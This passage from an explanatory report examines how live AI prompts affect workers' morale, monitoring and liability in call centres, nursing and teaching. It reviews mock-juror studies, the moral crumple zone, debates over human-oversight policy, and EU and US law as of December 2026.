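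The agents' tone hardly changed, since it was already at 0.89 and had little room to improve. Customers were therefore probably responding to something else, such as quicker answers or clearer English, which also improved. Agents may well feel more competent when customers no longer ask for the manager, but the researchers did not directly measure how agents felt.

Pay could also have kept agents in the job. Managers told the researchers that agents may have earned bigger bonuses with the assistant, because bonuses depended on speed and on solving problems. They also warned that the company commonly raises its targets when too many agents meet them, so the assistant could end up making agents' work harder. The study covers too short a period to show whether this happened. It also estimates that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours, which would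 benefit agents only if the company didn't cut their jobs.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly assigned customer service agents on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, to work with or without AI suggestions, which they could edit or ignore. Random assignment avoids the doubt about who received the tool. Customers gave agents with the tool higher ratings on average but were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days.

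But the best agents received lower ratings with the tool, and their customers came back for help more often. These agents were handling several chats at once, and using the suggestions seems to have kept them away from each customer for longer. The experiment measured service rather than morale, but a strong agent whose ratings fall has a reason to resent a tool that makes a weaker colleague's day easier.

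### Nurses and scores they dispute

Nurses' unions have been among the most vocal critics of AI at work. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and members in early 2024 and called for an immediate pause on AI in health care. According to Advisory Board (2024), 60% of respondents didn't trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Half said their employer used software to score how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed, and 69% of those nurses said their own assessments differed from the software's.

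The union surveyed its own members about a technology it opposes, and a disagreement between a nurse and the software doesn't show which was right. The software can also lack information the nurse already has, since it depends on what nurses have had time to record. These scores differ somewhat from live prompts, because they describe how much care a patient needs without telling the nurse what to do next. They may still be worse for morale than a suggested sentence, because a nurse can ignore the sentence but can't avoid the effects of a score that leaves the ward short of staff.

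In a 2026 survey, 53% of nurses who used AI said they trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of those who didn't use it, according to *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*. Using AI may have increased their trust, or nurses who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it. During the strike by New York nurses in early 2026, some picket signs read "Ask for a real nurse" and "Pay me like one of your AI robots", as Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. Those nurses seem to have been as worried about pay and replacement as about bad advice.

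### Why teachers and agents react differently

The most obvious difference is that the call-centre agents could ignore the assistant, and often did, while many teachers in Houston had no such choice. Even when a school's use is "optional", the principal may be the one who opts in. Traianou and colleagues' interviewees mostly wanted some shared material, but one secondary English teacher said the problem comes "when you must use it unmodified".

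The effects also depend on experience. Departures fell most clearly among newer agents, and Alibaba's best agents did worse with the tool. There may be a similar pattern in the English survey, where standardised curricula were associated with lower confidence among secondary teachers, who are mostly subject specialists, but not among primary teachers, who have to teach subjects they may barely know. This evidence is weak because the primary group included only 80 non-users.

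People also mind losing some parts of a job much more than others. An agent who gets a good suggestion spends less time dealing with an angry customer, and few people take the job for that part of the work. A teacher who gets a finished lesson loses the planning, and one English teacher called thinking about what her students need "half the joy". But a finished lesson may be a relief to a teacher who plans late into the evening. JanaBeth Francis, a school administrator in Kentucky, told Korbey that her mother and grandmother taught from textbooks and never thought that writing a curriculum was their job.

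A live suggestion also fits the client better than a script written months earlier. Among the English users, 28% complained that their materials didn't suit their pupils, and much of the saved time seems to have gone into adapting them. An AI that responds to a child's mistake could spare teachers some of that work. But if the school requires teachers to use the AI's wording, they would lose the choice that the call-centre agents kept.

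These explanations overlap, because the agents were mostly newer, freer to refuse and doing more routine work. The studies also used different measures. The English study collected opinions, while the Texas and call-centre studies counted departures, which depend partly on pay and the availability of other jobs. It would be a mistake to predict from the call-centre or Houston results whether teachers will like live AI.

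### Being watched

*Are you on slide 8 yet?* takes its title from an interview with a secondary English teacher. Every English teacher along the corridor had to show the same presentation at the same time, and senior leaders would look in to ask which slide they had reached. The teacher called it "horrific". Other interviewees also saw standardised curricula as a way to monitor their work and a sign that managers didn't trust their expertise.

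A script makes this kind of monitoring easy because anyone can check a slide number from the doorway. Judging whether a teacher has explained fractions well takes some knowledge of fractions and of the class. A primary teacher told the researchers that she didn't want to make her own slides, but wanted the confidence to say, "I skipped those slides, and I know why." A manager who asks why may learn something about the class, but just counting the skipped slides will discourage her from using her judgment.

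The call centre was different because managers checked some of each agent's chats even before the assistant was introduced. The assistant's private suggestions gave agents a way to improve the figures managers judged them on, which could make the monitoring easier to bear.

Live AI prompting could let schools and clinics monitor staff more closely, as call centres already do, because software can record every prompt and every refusal. This monitoring may have mixed effects. After Penda introduced comparisons with colleagues, among other changes, its clinicians resolved more red alerts, but those who had left the most alerts unresolved got worse. The comparisons may have discouraged them, or they may have had the lowest opinion of the tool from the start.

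None of these studies separates the effect of the prompts from the effect of being monitored. A tutoring company could do so by giving all its tutors the same optional suggestions, letting managers see how often a randomly chosen group follows them, and telling tutors which group they are in. It could then compare how many tutors in each group quit, how stressed they said they were, and how often they sent a bad suggestion unchanged. If the monitored tutors sent more bad suggestions, monitoring would be harming the children as well as the tutors. The company would also have to tell tutors whether it might use the record against them after a mistake, because that could worry them more than managers seeing how often they follow suggestions.

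## Who answers when a prompted decision goes wrong?

A record of which prompts a practitioner accepted or refused can hurt them most after a mistake, when everyone who reads it already knows how the case ended.

Imagine a nurse whose patient, two days after bowel surgery, has a fast pulse and seems slightly confused. Software that reads the chart sends the nurse a live prompt: this is probably pain, so give the prescribed painkiller and check again in four hours. The nurse thinks the patient looks sicker than pain would explain. Accepting the prompt takes one tap, while overriding it means picking a reason from a menu, typing an explanation and phoning a busy doctor. The nurse accepts it, but the patient has sepsis and needs intensive care by the next check.

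### Four parties to the mistake

The nurse is the easiest person to hold accountable. Their name is on the chart, the hospital can discipline them, a licensing board can suspend them and the family can sue. Clinicians mostly expect this. Most participants in the UK interview study *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* thought clinicians should bear the ultimate responsibility, though one doctor asked how much blame the developers would bear for wrong advice. A consultant psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable for following bad advice, and said that with no law on the question, each AI-assisted decision felt "like standing on sand".

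The hospital chose the software, set the number of nurses on the ward and made refusing a prompt slower than accepting one. In many countries an employer has to pay for its employees' negligence, so the hospital may well pay the family even if the nurse loses their job. The family could also sue over the hospital's own failings, such as ignoring earlier complaints about the software.

The vendor may have built a bad product or failed to disclose its limits. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgical society, gives examples of what could make a developer liable, including biased training data, poor testing and failing to warn that nobody has validated the system for certain patients. The vendor's obvious defence is that the prompt was only advice and a trained nurse made the decision. In the EU, a new product liability law is due to cover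 software sold from 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured patient won't have to prove that the vendor was careless, but will still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm.

The regulator may have approved the software, or decided that it needed no approval. Regulators usually answer to a legislature and seldom compensate a patient. *Artificial intelligence applications in oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy for colon cancer* warns that when so many parties share responsibility, the patient may get no compensation and the cause may remain unknown.

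### Why following the prompt is safer

Suppose the prompt had correctly warned of sepsis and the nurse had overridden it. The log would show a correct warning, the nurse's name and a typed reason that looks foolish in hindsight. When the nurse follows a wrong prompt, the log shows only one tap, like hundreds of others that week.

If practitioners have to justify overriding a prompt but not following one, following is the safe choice for them even when it is wrong for the client. This asymmetry of blame can affect even a brave and diligent nurse, because the chance of being blamed depends on both how likely the patient is to come to harm and how likely people are to blame the nurse if that happens.

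Suppose people blame the nurse half the time when harm follows an accepted prompt and three-quarters of the time when it follows an override. (A study of mock jurors found a gap of about that size, though in a different situation.) If the prompt's plan would harm 12 patients in 100 and the nurse's own plan would harm 9, the nurse would be blamed in 6 cases for following the prompt and in 6.75 for overriding it. The nurse's plan is better for patients but slightly worse for the nurse. On these figures, the nurse's plan has to cut the risk of harm by more than a third before it also lowers the nurse's risk of blame.

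*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes the liability policy at a branch of a traditional Chinese medicine hospital in Shenzhen. A clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If the AI and the clinician were both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts jointly review the case. The developer is liable for a proven design flaw, and clinicians are liable if they skip the required checks. The policy still gives an unsure clinician a reason to follow the AI, because an error made by overriding it brings individual liability, while an error made by both goes to joint review.

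Employers have a fair reason to question overrides more closely than accepted prompts. When a tool is usually right, most overrides are mistakes, and at Penda a panel of physicians judged most departures from the alerts unjustified. But an employer that asks only about overrides misses the bad prompts that people accepted. It could also ask for a reason after a random sample of accepted prompts, perhaps one in fifty, and judge every answer by what the practitioner could have known at the time.

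It's unclear how much the asymmetry changes what people do. Doctors in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, worried about legal risk when their assessment differed from the software's. But Allegheny County's call screeners rejected about a third of the flags that they needed a supervisor's approval to override. Penda's clinicians often rejected alerts too, though they didn't have to write a justification. A hospital could test the effect by requiring a typed reason for overrides on some wards and not on others, then comparing how often staff follow bad prompts in simulated cases.

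### How mock jurors judge doctors

Some legal scholars expected doctors to avoid AI advice because courts favour standard care, so a doctor who followed an unusual recommendation would be in legal trouble if it went wrong.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 US adults each read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

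*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023 and added members of the German public and 248 German doctors. The doctors matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries decide between experts hired by each side.

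| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual (rejected) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Unusual (accepted) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard (rejected) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. But that doctor also gave an unusual dose, so the rating reflects both faults. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. Among Americans in 2020, a doctor whose choice matched the AI's advice scored 1.2 points higher for either dose. By 2023 the advantage was 0.4 points. Among German doctors it was 0.8 points for the unusual dose and 0.2 for the standard one, and the 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

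So following the AI protects a doctor somewhat, even when the AI was wrong. The protection shrank, perhaps because Americans had seen more AI mistakes by 2023, though the two surveys also excluded different shares of participants for inattention. Nearly all the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that people were generally fairly forgiving.

In one experiment, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed something the AI had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Slightly over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

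Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often such all-clear results are wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. A Copenhagen dispatcher who missed a cardiac arrest despite an alert would have a much better defence if the court knew that about four in five alerts were false. Employers who want staff to use their own judgment should therefore measure and publish the tool's error rates, since a practitioner usually can't do this alone.

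The order in which a radiologist and an AI read a scan can also affect whether jurors blame the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors in which a radiologist wrongly saw no bleed on a scan the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% if they had read it both before and after. Everett and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy when doctors answered before seeing the AI's advice, so reading the scan before the AI flags it could protect the doctor in court without helping the patient much.

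Grayson Baird of Brown University, who worked on both radiology experiments, argues that radiologists now have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to extra scans, tests and anxiety for patients. This seems likely, but the experiments studied jurors, not how radiologists respond.

Real trials also differ from these experiments, whose participants read a short story, heard no rival experts and didn't deliberate. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident that the advice would harm the patient should reject it, because preventing the harm also prevents a lawsuit. The experiments cover only doctors. When a tutor or support agent makes a mistake, a manager reviewing the log usually judges it.

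### The moral crumple zone

The nurse could become what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone: a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected.

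Elish's clearest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Another valve, which maintenance staff had left closed two days earlier, blocked the backup supply, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

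A headline about human error leaves out everyone but the operators. They did make the mistake, but other people had designed a control room that misled them, ignored weeks of trouble with the filters and told staff to cut corners on testing valves.

Certification can have the same effect. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after the autopilot disengaged and the crew mishandled the aircraft. *Unsafe at any AUC (2026)* quotes Elish's argument that the autopilot hadn't malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. The same could happen with a prompting tool. If the vendor certifies the quality of the advice and nobody certifies how tired nurses use it, investigators will conclude that the software worked and the nurse made a mistake.

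The third case is less clear. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle after its software failed to recognise her. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable and later charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. But investigators found that the driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. People in the crumple zone can be partly to blame, and the concept is useful mainly for asking who else should share the blame.

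Experiments suggest that people do shift blame onto the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams (2026)* reports that, after a bad outcome, people held a human more responsible when their teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even though people are usually quick to blame machines. In *Don't blame me (2026)*, 274 people oversaw a simulated drone through ten critical situations while an AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Participants assigned no more responsibility to the AI or its developer when the system left them one option than when it left them all six.

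How well the idea fits live prompting depends on how much discretion the professional has. FEV's tutors could ignore Tutor CoPilot without consequences, so a tutor who sent a silly suggestion to a child could fairly be held responsible for it. The nurse in the example had a doubt and the formal power to act on it, but doing so would have taken time that the hospital hadn't provided. The nurse had only partial control, so it is fair to divide the responsibility, but this is hard to do when the log records only the nurse's tap.

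### Does a human check protect anyone?

Many governments have responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they often make things worse. He concludes that people mostly can't catch and correct the algorithm's mistakes the way the policies require. The requirement still makes the algorithm look safe. An agency can then adopt a flawed tool because a human has the final say, and when the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the human.

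Green therefore wants to move the burden from the frontline worker to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only after public review of its case and democratic approval.

For the nurse's hospital, this would mean showing that its own nurses, with their usual number of patients, catch a reasonable share of wrong prompts. That would be hard but possible. The hospital couldn't plant errors in real patients' care, so it would have to use simulations. Colorado's trial of child-protection scores, in which workers with the score apparently did better than the score would have done alone, is the kind of evidence Green asks for. The proposal was written for government, though, and a private clinic has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval.

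The reply is that a named, licensed person is still the client's best protection. The nurse is at the bedside and can notice when a patient looks worse than the numbers indicate. The family can ask the nurse what happened, and a licensing board can stop a dangerous nurse from working anywhere, while few authorities have that power over a software company. Sharing responsibility among four parties could leave the patient with each one blaming the others. Most of the profession seems to agree. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a research review, found thirteen papers that kept responsibility with the clinician, although two noted that vendors and the people who design the workflow increasingly influence the decision.

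There is also evidence that accountability makes people more careful. In an experiment published in 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. A nurse whom nobody could blame might therefore accept bad prompts more readily. But people in the experiment had to answer for getting decisions right, whereas people filling in an override form have to explain only why they disagreed with the prompt.

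Green doesn't want to remove the nurse, and few of Green's critics would defend a nurse who has no time to think, so the two sides disagree mainly about hospitals that can't show their oversight works. Green's rule would keep the tool out of those hospitals. A defender of the nurse could answer that the alternative is the same overworked nurse without help, and that imperfect oversight of a mostly sound tool may be better for patients. Which is better depends on how good the unassisted nurse is and how often the tool is wrong, so a general rule is likely to be wrong in some hospitals.

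### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is unusually explicit about prompts that only suggest. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and decide in any situation to disregard or override it. Providers must also enable that person to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions.

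The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as education and employment, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Systems on sale before the relevant date can mostly stay on sale without meeting the new rules unless their design changes significantly, so some schools and clinics will be able to keep using older tools.

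Whether Article 14 reaches a live prompt depends on what the tool is for, more than on how forcefully it gives advice:

| Live prompt | Article 14, once it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Diagnosis or treatment advice for a clinician | Yes, if the software is a medical device that needs outside approval |
| Cardiac arrest alert for an emergency dispatcher | Probably, since the high-risk list includes systems that classify emergency calls |
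| Advice to a caseworker on who qualifies for public benefits | Yes, in most cases |
| Suggested reply for a tutor | Probably not, unless the tool also assesses what the pupil has learned |
| Suggested reply for a support agent | No, unless the tool also evaluates the agent |

As the last two rows show, a company could offer support agents suggested replies without entering the high-risk category. Using the same software to score the agents' performance would bring the company into that category, because the list covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

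The July amendments also narrowed the high-risk category in one respect. A product's "safety component" can count as high-risk, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance. A vendor might want to describe every prompt as user assistance. That label wouldn't exempt diagnostic software that is itself the medical device, but it could exempt a helpful feature inside another product.

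Article 14 has weaknesses even where it applies. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider has the duty to make people aware of automation bias, while over-reliance happens in the workplace and depends partly on how the employer organises the work. A provider can't give a nurse fewer patients, for example, though the employer does have to choose competent people to oversee the system. A breach is also hard to prove, because an investigator would have to show that the nurse relied too much on the prompt. That requires knowing what the right decision was, and in many cases nobody knows that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with a requirement that oversight be "effective".

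Most important for the nurse, Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the software, but it doesn't stop the hospital from disciplining a person who does.

#### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

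Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves out most live prompts because a practitioner makes the decision. But European data-protection authorities don't count approving every recommendation unread as real human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a recommendation to refuse someone a benefit could come under Article 22 if caseworkers nearly always followed such recommendations. An adherence rate close to 100% could then be evidence that the decisions are automated, even if a manager presents it as proof that the tool works.

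Article 22 may change, because the European Parliament was still working on a separate proposal to amend data-protection law in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

### American law and union contracts

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if it only advises a health professional, doesn't analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. Congress in effect accepted the professional's check as a substitute for the regulator's, which is close to the arrangement Green objects to. That is reasonable for a doctor reading a reference at a desk, but much less so for a nurse who has a dozen patients and must respond to a prompt immediately.

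Several states have passed laws to keep a licensed person in charge. In California, a health insurer can't let AI deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or other qualified professional has to make that decision. Illinois has barred AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own since August 2025. Therapists there may use it for support but keep full responsibility for its output. Texas lets clinicians use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell the patient that AI is being used.

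These laws help patients who fear that no human will look at their case. They do less for clinicians, because a duty to review the AI's work also gives others a reason to blame them, and a right to make the decision doesn't protect them from an employer who dislikes that decision.

A union contract can deal with that more directly. The New York nurses who went on strike in early 2026 included limits on hospitals' use of AI among their demands. For the nurse in the example, the most useful clause would let her override the AI on professional judgment, forbid discipline for overrides made in good faith, and stop managers from using her override rate in appraisals. It would also need to cover staffing, because a nurse with no time to phone the doctor can't make much use of a right to override.

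#### Teaching

American lawmakers have mostly tried to stop AI from replacing teachers and have paid less attention to AI that advises them. A 2024 California law requires the instructor of record in a community college course to be a qualified person, but it doesn't restrict what software may suggest to that person. In 2025, Nevada barred public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

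A Texas bill, Leo Wilson's *H.B. No. 2400*, would have gone much further. From the 2025–26 school year, it would have barred school districts and charter schools from using AI to teach pupils, or to "replace or supplement" a teacher's role in teaching or interacting with them. Because of the word "supplement", it would probably have banned Tutor CoPilot and any device that prompts a teacher mid-lesson, even if the teacher could easily ignore it. The bill didn't become law.

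Such a ban would have protected teachers' judgment from bad prompts but also denied them good ones. Without it, a Texas district can use live prompts and decide for itself whether teachers may refuse them. Nashville's teachers are in much the same position with their human coaches, so the district, or whatever agreement its teachers can negotiate, has to settle Weber's question about who has the final say.
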